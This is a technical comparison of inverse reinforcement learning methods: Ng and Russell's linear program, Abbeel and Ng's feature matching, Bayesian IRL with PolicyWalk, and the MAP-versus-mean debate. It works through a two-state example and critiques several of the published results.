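# Bayesian, Gradient-Based and Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning Compared

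## The inverse problem and its first solutions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function an agent is pursuing from its behaviour and a model of its environment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the rewards and an algorithm works out how to behave. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) adopts his formulation, in which the inputs are measurements of the agent's behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of the environment, and the output is the reward function the agent is optimising.

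Ramachandran and Amir distinguish two uses for such a reward function. One is to learn the reward for its own sake, as when a biologist models an animal or a poker program models its opponent. The other is apprenticeship learning, which uses demonstrations to obtain a policy that performs well under the unknown reward, whether or not the learner recovers that reward. Highway driving is a common example. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians, and they doubt that they could write down the weights, although they can drive. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a slight change in the environment is likely to make a policy that copies the demonstrator's actions unusable, while the reward still describes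 the task. Their examples of IRL in practice include a helicopter controller built on an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, and route prediction for taxis.

Infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and some of them are absurd. Bayesian methods address this ambiguity by computing a probability distribution over rewards, gradient-based methods fit a single reward, and game-theoretic methods treat the problem as a game and look for an equilibrium. All three build on a small set of definitions and on two early algorithms, from 2000 and 2004.

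### Rewards, policies and values

Most IRL work models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. In the basic IRL problem, the learner knows everything except R. Rewards may depend on the state, the state and action, or the whole transition. Ramachandran and Amir use rewards that depend only on the state, arguing that IRL data usually carry little information about the value of individual actions and that a more complex reward function would make overfitting more likely.

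A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value from state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V^π(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s.

The Q-value is the expected discounted reward from taking action a first and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V^π(s′), summing over s′.

A policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, it picks an action with the highest Q-value under that same policy. V* and Q* denote the values under an optimal policy. A planner is any procedure that computes an optimal or near-optimal policy for a given reward, and running it repeatedly is the main computational burden in most IRL methods. The expert is the agent whose behaviour the learner observes, though the conventional name does not imply that the agent acts perfectly.

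With many states it is impractical to treat every state's reward as a separate unknown. The usual remedy is a linear reward, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a vector of known features and w a vector of unknown weights. In the driving case one feature might record a collision and another whether the car is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted sum of each feature along its path:

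μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Because the reward is linear, the value of a policy from its starting point is w·μ(π). The feature expectations μ(π) are therefore enough to compute the policy's value for any weights w. A learner can estimate the expert's feature expectations without knowing w by averaging discounted feature totals over recorded trajectories.

### A world with two states

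A small example with two states, A and B, shows what the methods disagree about. In each state the agent can stay or move to the other, and the chosen action always takes effect. The discount factor is 0.5. The agent receives a reward of r_A for each step it begins in A and r_B for each step it begins in B. The expert starts in A, moves to B and stays there.

Write d = r_B − r_A. From either state the agent can choose to be in A or in B on the next step, so the best available future is the same from both, and the optimal values differ only by the immediate reward:

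V*(B) − V*(A) = d.

In A, moving leads to B and staying leads back to A. In B it is the other way round. The advantage of the expert's action over the alternative is therefore

Q*(A, move) − Q*(A, stay) = γ[V*(B) − V*(A)] = γd

Q*(B, stay) − Q*(B, move) = γ[V*(B) − V*(A)] = γd,

which is d/2 in both states. With r_A = 0 and r_B = 1, for instance, moving out of A is worth 1 and staying there one more step is worth 0.5.

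The feasible reward set contains every pair (r_A, r_B) under which the expert's policy is optimal, which here means every pair with d ≥ 0. With r_A on the horizontal axis and r_B on the vertical axis, the set is the half-plane on and above the diagonal. Watching the expert for longer will not shrink the set, because the expert will keep staying in B.

### Ng and Russell's condition and linear program

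Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described this set for any finite MDP. Relabel the actions so that the expert's choice in every state has the name a₁. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, with row P₁(i) for state i, and let Pₐ(i) be the corresponding row for some other action a. For rewards that depend only on the state, the expert's policy is optimal if and only if

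(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

for every state i and every alternative action a. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the list of state values under the expert's policy. Multiplying it by P₁(i) − Pₐ(i) gives the difference in expected next-state value between the expert's action and the alternative, and the current reward drops out because both actions collect it. The condition thus requires that no single deviation, followed by a return to the expert's policy, does better. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that when the inequality is strict throughout, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. In the two-state world the values under the expert's policy are r_A + r_B in A and 2r_B in B, and the condition reduces in both states to d ≥ 0.

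The condition is linear in R, which makes it easy to compute with, but it is also weak. If R equals the same constant c everywhere, every policy earns c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal and the left-hand side is zero for every state and action. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also observe that the feasible set, which they call the reward optimality region, always contains the constant rewards. Komanduru and Honorio list a geometric case in which only the zero reward makes the expert optimal, but this case can never arise because every constant reward also makes the expert optimal.

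Ng and Russell called the problem degeneracy and dealt with it by stating preferences. Among the rewards that pass the condition, theirs is the one that solves a linear program:

maximise Σᵢ minₐ (P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R − λ‖R‖₁

subject to the optimality condition and |R(i)| ≤ R_max for every state.

The first term sums, over states, the margin between the expert's action and the next-best one, so it favours rewards that clearly separate the expert's policy from the alternatives. The second term penalises the sum of the absolute rewards, which favours functions that are zero in most states. The bound R_max is needed because doubling all the rewards doubles the margin, so without it the program would have no solution.

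On the two-state world the objective becomes 2(r_B − r_A) − λ(|r_A| + |r_B|). With R_max set to 1, the solution is r_A = −1 and r_B = 1 for any λ below 2. Any λ above 2 gives zero reward in both states, which the margin term was supposed to exclude. The sign of d therefore came from the demonstrations, but its size came from the analyst's choice of R_max and λ.

That matters only if the learner later acts in a different world. Suppose each move now carries a penalty of 0.3, so that going from A to B is worthwhile only if d exceeds 0.3. Under the reward (−1, 1) the learner should move, but under (0, 0.1), which also fits the demonstrations perfectly, it should stay in A. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call methods that choose an arbitrary member of the feasible set "best-case" methods, because they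 generalise correctly if the chosen reward is the expert's own. Empirical studies have found that they often fail to generalise.

Komanduru and Honorio use a different preference, replacing the margin term with a requirement that the left-hand side of the condition be at least 1 everywhere, and then minimising ‖R‖₁. This excludes constant rewards, provided that some reward makes the expert's policy strictly best. They also prove that, given enough samples, a reward computed from estimated transition probabilities makes the expert's policy optimal under the true ones, a guarantee that they say earlier methods lacked. The solution need not be unique. In the two-state world, their program requires d ≥ 1, and (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5) all reach the minimum.

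This problem persists in better formulations. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the feasible set through linear constraints on how often a policy visits each state and action, and they extend it to several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far from optimal it may be. They require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which rules out the all-zero reward but not the constant reward. They warn that a solver given only these constraints may return the constant reward.

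### Matching feature expectations

Ng and Russell's linear program needs the expert's whole policy. They offered another algorithm for the more realistic case of a finite set of recorded trajectories. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains that this algorithm assumes a linear reward, estimates the expert's value from the trajectories, and adjusts the weights to maximise how far that value exceeds the values of a list of candidate policies. For each new set of weights, the planner finds the best policy and adds it to the list.

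Abbeel and Ng kept the loop and changed its purpose. They gave up any promise to recover the reward and asked only for a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. If the true reward is linear in the features, with weights w whose absolute values sum to at most 1, that is enough:

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the difference in value between the learner and the expert under the true reward. The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because ‖w‖₂ is never larger than the sum of the absolute weights. The bound holds for every admissible w, so the learner does not need to know the true weights.

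To find such a policy, the algorithm starts from an arbitrary one and computes its feature expectations. It then looks for the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. If that margin is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it uses the planner to compute the optimal policy for the new weights, adds that policy to the list, and searches for weights again. The search is a quadratic program, the same one that a support vector machine solves to separate one point from a group of others. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that replaces the quadratic program with a geometric projection. In 40 runs on grids of 128 by 128 cells, the two versions converged at similar speeds, with the projection version slightly faster. Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm always ends, after a number of rounds that depends mainly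 on the number of features and the accuracy demanded.

The loop returns a list of policies. A person can inspect them and pick one, or the learner can mix them by drawing one at random at the start and following it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of drawing each policy. The mixture whose feature expectations are closest to μ_E meets the bound.

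In the two-state world, suppose one feature marks state A and the other marks state B, so the weights are r_A and r_B. The expert starts in A and has feature expectations (1, 1), from one step in A followed by a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 in B. An agent that never leaves A has (2, 0). If the algorithm begins with that agent's policy, its first weights point in the direction (−1, 1), with a margin of about 1.41. The planner then returns the policy "move to B and stay", the margin drops to zero, and the loop ends after a single planner call. The final weights, about (−0.71, 0.71), have the right sign but a meaningless size, and the policy matches the expert's exactly.

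Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward. This matters little for apprenticeship learning in a fixed environment. Even if the true reward is not quite linear in the features, the learner's shortfall grows only in proportion to the largest error in the linear approximation. The inequality does not help anyone who wants the reward itself or wants to plan in a different environment, because it compares two policies in the same MDP. It also uses the expert's performance as the standard, including the expert's mistakes.

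### An expert who makes mistakes

Ng and Russell's condition treats the expert as infallible. If the expert in the two-state world once stayed in A by accident and otherwise behaved as before, no reward with d ≠ 0 would explain all the recorded actions, and the constant rewards alone would remain. Much of the later literature therefore assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses each action with a probability that rises with its Q-value:

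P(a|s,R) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s,a′)), summing over all actions a′ available in s.

The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows its behavior approaches optimal. At every positive β, larger errors are rarer than smaller ones. Ramachandran and Amir write α for the same quantity and describe it as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Lazzati and Metelli use β for the temperature, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.

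In the two-state world the probability of the expert's action is the same in both states:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βγd)).

With β = 2 and d = 1 this is 0.73, and with β = 10 it is 0.993. With β = 2 and d = −1 it is 0.27. A reward on the wrong side of the diagonal is now a poorer explanation rather than an impossible one, and the size of d matters as well as its sign. But β and d enter only as a product, so a careful expert with a mild preference for B can behave identically to a careless one with a strong preference.

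Maximum-entropy IRL uses a closely related model, in which the expert maximises reward plus the entropy, or randomness, of its action choices. The expert's choice probabilities are also exponential in a Q-value, but this Q-value includes the entropy of future choices, so the two experts generally behave differently. In the two-state world they behave the same at matching temperatures, because both states offer the same options for the next step and the extra terms cancel.

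### Where the three families depart

Choi and Kim interpret the earlier IRL algorithms as different preferences for choosing among the feasible rewards. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian approach keeps every pair (r_A, r_B) rather than choosing one at the outset. It starts from a prior distribution over the pairs and uses the Boltzmann formula to update each pair's probability after every observed action. Pairs with d < 0 lose most of their probability but never all of it.

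A gradient method, such as the one Neu and Szepesvári proposed, works with one pair of values for r_A and r_B at a time. It computes the policy the pair implies, measures how far that policy departs from the recorded behaviour, and shifts r_A and r_B in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest. A strictly optimal policy gives the method no slope to follow, because the policy stays the same as d varies and then jumps when d changes sign.

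Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic approach starts from Abbeel and Ng's inequality and treats the problem as a two-player game. One player picks the reward weights under which the learner falls furthest behind the expert, and the other picks the policy that minimizes this worst-case shortfall.

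## A probability distribution over reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir treat the expert's actions as evidence about an unknown reward. After observing a list O of state–action pairs, (s₁,a₁) to (s_k,a_k), the learner updates its prior over reward functions, P(R), to a posterior, P(R|O).

The model makes two assumptions about the expert. One is that the expert is trying to maximise total reward and does not, for instance, take random actions now and then to explore. The other is that the expert's policy is stationary, so it does not change over time or in response to earlier events. Given the reward, the learner can then treat the observed choices as independent and multiply their probabilities:

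P(O|R) = P(a₁|s₁,R) × P(a₂|s₂,R) × … × P(a_k|s_k,R).

Each factor comes from the Boltzmann formula, so it rises with exp(βQ*(s,a)). The environment's transition probabilities also affect which states appear in the record, but they are the same for every reward and cancel out, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

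P(R|O) ∝ P(O|R) P(R).

### Why the likelihood needs a denominator

Ramachandran and Amir write the probability of each action as exp(βQ*(s,a))/Z. When they combine the observations, they treat the product of the Z terms as a constant, which leaves

P(R|O) ∝ exp(β Σ Q*(sᵢ,aᵢ)) P(R).

This would be correct if Z were the same for every reward. But the probabilities of the actions available in a state must sum to one, so Z has to be the sum of exp(βQ*(s,a′)) over those actions, and that sum changes with R.

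The difference is large even in the two-state world. Every action has a Q-value of 2 under the reward (1, 1) and 0 under (0, 0). Both rewards are constant, so observing behaviour cannot distinguish them. But with β = 2, the unnormalised formula multiplies the odds in favour of (1, 1) by e⁴, or about 55, for each observed action.

Later papers divide by the sum over actions, including those by Choi and Kim, Bajgar and colleagues, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, 2011). Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the 2007 likelihood ad hoc and "probably the weakest point in this approach". They also put a prior on β, so the learner infers the expert's reliability along with the reward, whereas Ramachandran and Amir fix β in advance.

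### Choosing a prior

When nothing specific is known about the problem, Ramachandran and Amir give every state's reward the same prior distribution, independently of the others. If only the range of the rewards is known, this can be a uniform distribution between −R_max and R_max. They also suggest setting P(R) = 1 everywhere if the analyst does not want to choose R_max. This fails with the normalised likelihood, because adding a constant to all the rewards does not change the probability of the observed behaviour. The prior times the likelihood therefore has an infinite integral, however long the record, and there is no valid posterior.

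In many practical problems, only a few states have significant rewards. For these problems, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a Gaussian prior, proportional to exp(−r²/2b²) for a reward r, or a Laplace prior, proportional to exp(−|r|/2b), where b sets the spread. Both peak at zero, but the Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, which suits a reward that is negligible in most states and large in a few.

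For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a Beta distribution with a peak at each end of the reward range. The density given in the paper is symmetric, so high rewards are as likely as low ones. An analyst who expects only a few goals would need to give the Beta distribution unequal parameters.

Their most specific prior is for adventure games, in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. A state consists of the agent's position and a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has the key. States that differ in one such fact are likely to have similar rewards. Whether a door is locked, for example, makes no difference once the agent has picked up the treasure chest. An Ising prior, which physicists developed to model magnets, expresses this:

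P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)).

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. J sets how strongly neighbours influence each other, and H shifts rewards up or down overall. With the signs as printed, J has to be negative for neighbours to have similar rewards.

Researchers are still designing new priors. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) covers demonstrations from experts who may have different goals. It assigns reward weights to each trajectory and uses a Dirichlet process prior, which lets trajectories share weights without the analyst fixing the number of groups.

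### Three actions in the two-state world

In the two-state world, setting β = 2 makes the product βγ equal to 1, so each of the expert's actions has probability

σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)),

where d = r_B − r_A and σ is the logistic function. Suppose that d is −1, 0 or 1, each with prior probability 1/3, and that the learner sees three actions: one move out of A and two decisions to stay in B.

| d | Prior | Probability of one action, σ(d) | Probability of all three, σ(d)³ | Posterior |
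|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.391 | 0.73 |

If the expert had also stayed in A once by mistake, that action would have multiplied the likelihood by σ(−d). The posterior would then be about 0.08, 0.34 and 0.58.

The likelihood depends on d but not on the sum r_A + r_B, so for any given d, the sum has the same distribution under the posterior as under the prior. If r_A and r_B have independent Gaussian priors with the same variance, the sum and the difference are also independent, and the sum's posterior equals its prior even after a million actions. A posterior can therefore be precise in one direction and identical to the prior in another.

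### From a posterior to a single answer

A learner often has to report one reward or act on one policy. Ramachandran and Amir choose how to summarize the posterior according to a loss function, which measures how bad each error is. If the loss is the squared distance between the true reward and the reported one, the best report is the posterior mean. If the loss is the sum of the absolute errors, the best report is the posterior median of each state's reward. The MAP estimate is suitable when all reports are equally bad except those that match the true reward or come within a tiny distance of it. In the example above, the mean of d is 0.69, while the median and the MAP estimate are both 1. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean or median to the MAP estimate in IRL because the posterior typically has several peaks, and the highest one may not represent the rest.

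For apprenticeship learning the cost depends on the policy. They define the policy loss as

L(R,π) = ‖V*(R) − V^π(R)‖_p,

which compares, state by state, the best achievable value with the value of the chosen policy π. The p-norm combines the shortfalls into one number: p = 1 adds them up, and p = 2 takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Their theorem is that, for every p, the expected loss is smallest under the optimal policy for the posterior-mean reward. The learner would then need to call the planner only once after computing the mean, instead of comparing all policies under all rewards.

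The proof rests on linearity. For a fixed policy with transition matrix P_π, the values are V^π(R) = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. Averaging over the posterior gives

E[V^π(R)] = (I − γP_π)⁻¹E[R],

so a policy's average value in each state equals its value under the mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest average value in every state at once. With p = 1, the expected loss is the sum of the average optimal values, which do not depend on π, minus the sum of the policy's average values. The theorem follows.

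It does not follow for other norms, and it is false for p = 2, as a small example shows. Suppose there are two separate decisions, in states X and Y, and two equally likely rewards, R₁ and R₂. In X, action a is worse than action b by 1 under R₁ and better by 2 under R₂. In Y, action c is better than action e by 1.1 under R₁ and worse by 1 under R₂. The optimal policy for the mean reward chooses a and c. It loses 1 in X under R₁ and 1 in Y under R₂, so its loss is 1 in either case. If the learner chooses a and e instead, it loses 1 in X and 1.1 in Y under R₁, and nothing under R₂. The expected sum of losses rises from 1 to 1.05, but the expected loss with p = 2 falls from 1 to about 0.74, because the 2-norm of the two losses under R₁ is less than their sum.

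The result that still holds is the one most learners need. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) adapt the theorem to expected discounted return from a starting distribution, which is also linear in the reward. They prove it for any distribution over bounded rewards, in both finite and continuous state spaces.

### Ng and Russell's method as a MAP estimate

Ramachandran and Amir also state that Ng and Russell's earlier linear program returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known to the learner. They give no proof, but both objectives penalize the L1 norm of the reward. Up to additive constants, the log-posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior, and the log of the Laplace prior is −‖R‖₁/2b. This term matches the linear program's penalty λ‖R‖₁, and a narrower prior corresponds to a larger λ.

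The data terms match less closely. With Z held constant, the log-likelihood is β times the sum of the Q-values of the expert's actions, whereas the linear program uses the margin between each of those actions and the next-best one. Suppose the learner sees one action in each state of the two-state world, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the penalty is weak. The unnormalised posterior then peaks at (1, 1), a constant reward, while the linear program returns (−1, 1). Normalising over actions moves the posterior's peak to (−1, 1) too. A stronger penalty separates the two methods again, because log σ(d) flattens as d grows and the margin does not. The theorem identifies the prior that corresponds to Ng and Russell's penalty, but the two methods are not equivalent in general.

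### Mean or peak

Choi and Kim argue that IRL should use the MAP estimate rather than the posterior mean. The posterior mean averages over the whole space of rewards, including infinitely many under which the expert's behaviour is not optimal. They show that the expert's behaviour can also fail to be optimal under the mean itself.

Their example is a chain of five states, s₁ to s₅, with a discount factor of 0.9. Action a₁ moves one state to the right with probability 0.6 and one to the left with probability 0.4. Action a₂ always returns to s₁. The true rewards are 0.1 in s₁, 1 in s₅ and 0 in between, so the best policy is to take a₁ everywhere. The learner sees the optimal action in every state and knows that the three middle rewards are 0. For the other two it has Gaussian priors with means 0.1 and 1 and variance 1, and it considers only rewards between 0 and 1. The posterior mean falls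 outside the feasible reward set, and the optimal policy for it takes a₂ in s₁. With a uniform prior, that policy takes a₂ in s₂ as well. The optimal policy for the MAP estimate matches the expert's under both priors.

The example is less damaging than it looks. Choi and Kim say that they set the prior mean to the true reward, but truncating the Gaussians at 0 and 1 moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. If a blocked move at the end of the chain leaves the agent in place, a₁ is optimal in s₁ only when the reward in s₁ is at most about 0.26 times the reward in s₅. The learner's prior mean was therefore far outside the feasible set, and the demonstrations were too weak to move the posterior mean into it.

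They were weak because the model allows for mistakes. Linear inequalities define the feasible set, so it is convex, and any average of rewards inside it also lies inside it. If the posterior mean lies outside the set, the posterior must give some weight to rewards outside it. The learner then believes that the expert may have erred, so it has no reason to copy every action.

If the expert is infallible, the MAP estimate can go wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) describes the posterior in this case as a Gaussian prior cut off at the boundaries of the feasible set, so finding its peak is a convex quadratic problem. In the two-state world with independent standard Gaussian priors, the peak is at (0, 0), which does not explain the expert's behaviour, while the mean of d is about 1.13.

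The dispute reflects two different aims. Choi and Kim judge a reward by whether it reproduces the expert's policy, while the theorem about the mean concerns expected loss under the true but unknown reward. The difference shows up when the learner has little data. Suppose it has seen only one action in the two-state world, so that the probabilities of d = −1, 0 and 1 are 0.18, 0.33 and 0.49, and must now act in a version where each move reduces the reward by 0.5. Under the MAP estimate, d = 1, it should move from A to B. Under the mean, d = 0.31, it should stay, which is better by 0.19 on average. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis explicitly aim to outperform the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own preferences, which requires departing from the demonstrated policy.

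In a larger example, Bajgar and colleagues gave the learner five demonstrations of five steps each in 100 random gridworlds of 64 states. They scored policies on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy under the true reward. The policy for the posterior mean reward scored 75.4 under the true reward. Averaged over the posterior, it scored 112.1, while the truly optimal policy scored 64.0. The truly optimal policy would have been a poor choice given what the learner knew, because the demonstrations covered at most 25 states and that policy did not avoid the others, where the posterior left room for negative rewards.

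Choi and Kim also compared the two summaries in a simulated car race with 3,150 states. Both recovered the policy of an expert who preferred to drive slowly. For an expert who liked speed, the policy for the MAP estimate reached the goal in 24.8 steps on average, close to the expert's 20.4, while the policy for the mean took 33.0. The two sets of weights were similar, but the mean put slightly more weight on speed relative to the goal, so the car kept driving fast around the track instead of finishing. The MAP estimate also did better in their gridworld tests.

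These results do not contradict the theorem, which holds on average when the prior and the model of the expert are correct and the mean is exact. In Choi and Kim's gridworld experiments, the expert acted optimally although the likelihood assumed occasional errors, and a sampling algorithm estimated the mean. Their results are evidence of how the two summaries perform under those conditions, which are common in practice. Both summaries remain in use. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents them as alternatives, and *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats Choi and Kim's objection to the mean.

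### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, drawing the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two imperfect experts. One learned its policy by Q-learning but was kept from converging fully. The other maximised its total reward over a limited number of future steps. Neither was exactly Boltzmann-rational, so both departed from the model's assumption about the expert. They gave the learner a uniform prior and estimated the posterior mean with their sampler, PolicyWalk.

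They compared their results with those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, measuring the distance between the inferred and true rewards and the policy loss summed over states. They report substantial improvements on both measures, but show them only as curves. For a 16-state MDP, they also compared samples from the posterior with the rewards that had produced the same expert trajectory, and found the two distributions very close. In the adventure games, the Ising prior gave a clearly smaller reward error than the uniform and Gaussian priors.

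Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis retested the method on random MDPs and mazes, averaging over 100 runs, and got less favourable results. They replaced PolicyWalk with a more standard sampler and started it from Ng and Russell's solution, since other starting points generally did worse. The method improved on that solution consistently but only slightly, and on average its policies were no better than the demonstrator's. Their own Bayesian method, with a normalised likelihood and a prior on β, outperformed the demonstrator even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. They attribute the older method's weakness to a very restrictive prior, but the missing denominator in its likelihood is another possible cause, and their comparison does not separate the two.

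## Computing the posterior

Bayes' theorem gives the relative height of the posterior at any single reward, but computing the mean, the median or a credible interval requires integrating over all rewards. Ramachandran and Amir note that the mean is hard to derive analytically even with a uniform prior. The difficulty comes from Q*, the highest Q-value that any policy achieves. For a fixed policy, the Q-value is linear in the reward, so Q* consists of linear pieces that meet where the optimal policy changes. An MDP with N states and k actions has up to k^N deterministic policies, and even within one piece the product of Boltzmann probabilities generally has no closed-form integral.

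Brute force works only for tiny problems. With 20 candidate values per state, the two-state world has 400 possible rewards, while a world of 64 states has more than 10⁸³. Each evaluation also takes a lot of computation, because the likelihood depends on Q*, which the learner normally has to call the planner to find.

### PolicyWalk

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, is a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method. It takes a random walk through the space of rewards that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The average of the visited rewards then approximates the posterior mean. The walk proceeds as follows:

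1. Pick a random reward R on a grid with spacing δ, and run the planner to find its optimal policy π.
2. Propose a neighbouring grid point R̃, chosen at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of π under R̃. Because π is fixed, they are linear in the reward and need no planning.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than π's choice in the same state, π is no longer optimal. Run the planner again, starting from π, to find the new optimal policy. Otherwise keep π.
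5. Move to R̃ with probability min{1, P(R̃|O)/P(R|O)}, taking its optimal policy along. Otherwise stay at R with the old policy. Return to step 2.

Steps 3 and 4 reduce computation because neighbouring rewards usually share an optimal policy. When they do not, the new policy is usually close enough to the old one for the planner to find it in a few iterations. Step 5 uses only a ratio, so the posterior's normalising constant cancels. The denominator of the likelihood must still be computed, but this takes little extra work because step 3 already produces the Q-values of all actions.

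Suppose the two-state world has β = 2 and the learner observes the same three actions as before, one move out of A and two decisions to stay in B. The walk is at (0, 1), where d = 1, and proposes (1, 1), where d = 0. Moving to B and staying there is still optimal, though other policies are now equally good, so the learner does not re-plan. The likelihood falls from 0.391 to 0.125, so with a uniform prior the walk accepts with probability 0.32. If it accepts and then proposes (1, 0), staying in A becomes better than moving to B, and the planner has to find the new policy. The likelihood falls to 0.019, and the walk accepts with probability 0.16.

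### When the walk is provably fast

Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps, provided that the prior is uniform and R_max, the bound on the rewards, is O(1/N). They rely on a theorem by Applegate and Kannan about random walks in a cube. The number of steps in that theorem grows with e^(2κ), where κ measures how far the log of the density departs from being concave. Q* is convex in the reward, so the log-likelihood is not concave. But it stays within

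κ = 2βNR_max/(1 − γ)

of a linear function, the one obtained by fixing any single policy. If R_max shrinks in proportion to 1/N, κ stays bounded as the number of states grows.

The proof assumes there are about as many observed actions as states. It also omits the likelihood's denominator. A similar bound holds with the denominator included, because the log-probability of each action still varies by at most a multiple of βR_max/(1 − γ).

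The bound on the rewards is a more serious problem, because it affects the posterior when β is fixed. Ramachandran and Amir call it "not really a restriction", since multiplying all the rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but that argument applies only to a single reward function. In the two-state world, if the rewards lie between −1 and 1, the three actions favour d = 2 over d = −2 by e⁶, or about 403 to 1. If the rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the same actions can favour one reward over another by at most e^0.6, or 1.8 to 1. The posterior mean of d is 0.70 with the wider range and 0.01 with the narrower range, which becomes 0.10 after rescaling. If moving carries a penalty of 0.3, a learner with the mean of 0.70 should go from A to B, but a learner with the mean of 0.10 should stay in A.

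Raising β by the same factor would restore the likelihood but also the original κ, and the bound would then grow exponentially with N. The theorem therefore guarantees fast sampling only when the whole record can shift the odds between any two rewards by at most a constant factor that does not depend on the number of states. It does not show that PolicyWalk is slow in other cases.

### Climbing to the peak

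Choi and Kim avoid sampling by looking only for the MAP estimate. They start from one reward and repeatedly move it in the direction that increases the posterior fastest. This requires the derivative of Q* with respect to the reward, which exists almost everywhere.

Computing each gradient requires an optimal policy and a matrix inverse, so the algorithm stores both. It also stores the linear inequalities that define the feasible reward set of each policy found so far. When a step leads to a new reward, the algorithm checks whether that reward satisfies any stored set of inequalities, and calls the planner only if it satisfies none. PolicyWalk makes a similar check, but only against its current policy.

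With this method they estimated a separate weight for each of the 1,024 cells in a 32-by-32 grid. They list no sampler results with separate cell weights for this grid or a 24-by-24 one. But the method doesn't give the learner the full distribution, so the learner has no measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The search may also end at one of the posterior's lower peaks.

### Planning in advance

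Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the sampling but do all the planning beforehand. They choose a set of training rewards, find the optimal policy for each, and record the states and actions those policies produce. To estimate the likelihood of an expert's state–action pair (s,a) under a new reward R, they take a weighted average over the training records:

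P̂(s,a|R) = Σⱼ K(s,a; sⱼ,aⱼ) K′(R,Rⱼ) / Σⱼ K′(R,Rⱼ).

K is large when two state–action pairs are close, and K′ is large when two rewards are close. A reward is therefore plausible if agents with similar rewards behaved like the expert. Unlike the Boltzmann likelihood, this estimate models the state as well as the action, so the states the expert visits also count as evidence.

They prove that, as the training set and the demonstrations both grow, the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the same behaviour as the true one. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and kernel estimates get worse quickly as dimensions are added. On a 2-by-2 grid, the posterior resembled the one from Ramachandran and Amir's method. On a 5-by-5 grid, with 25 separate rewards, the posterior mean still explained the demonstrations but was clearly wrong in some states. For larger problems, they used a few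 features instead of a separate reward for each state. In a simulated sepsis-treatment task, a neural network compressed 46 state features and the action into three numbers, and the learner inferred three weights.

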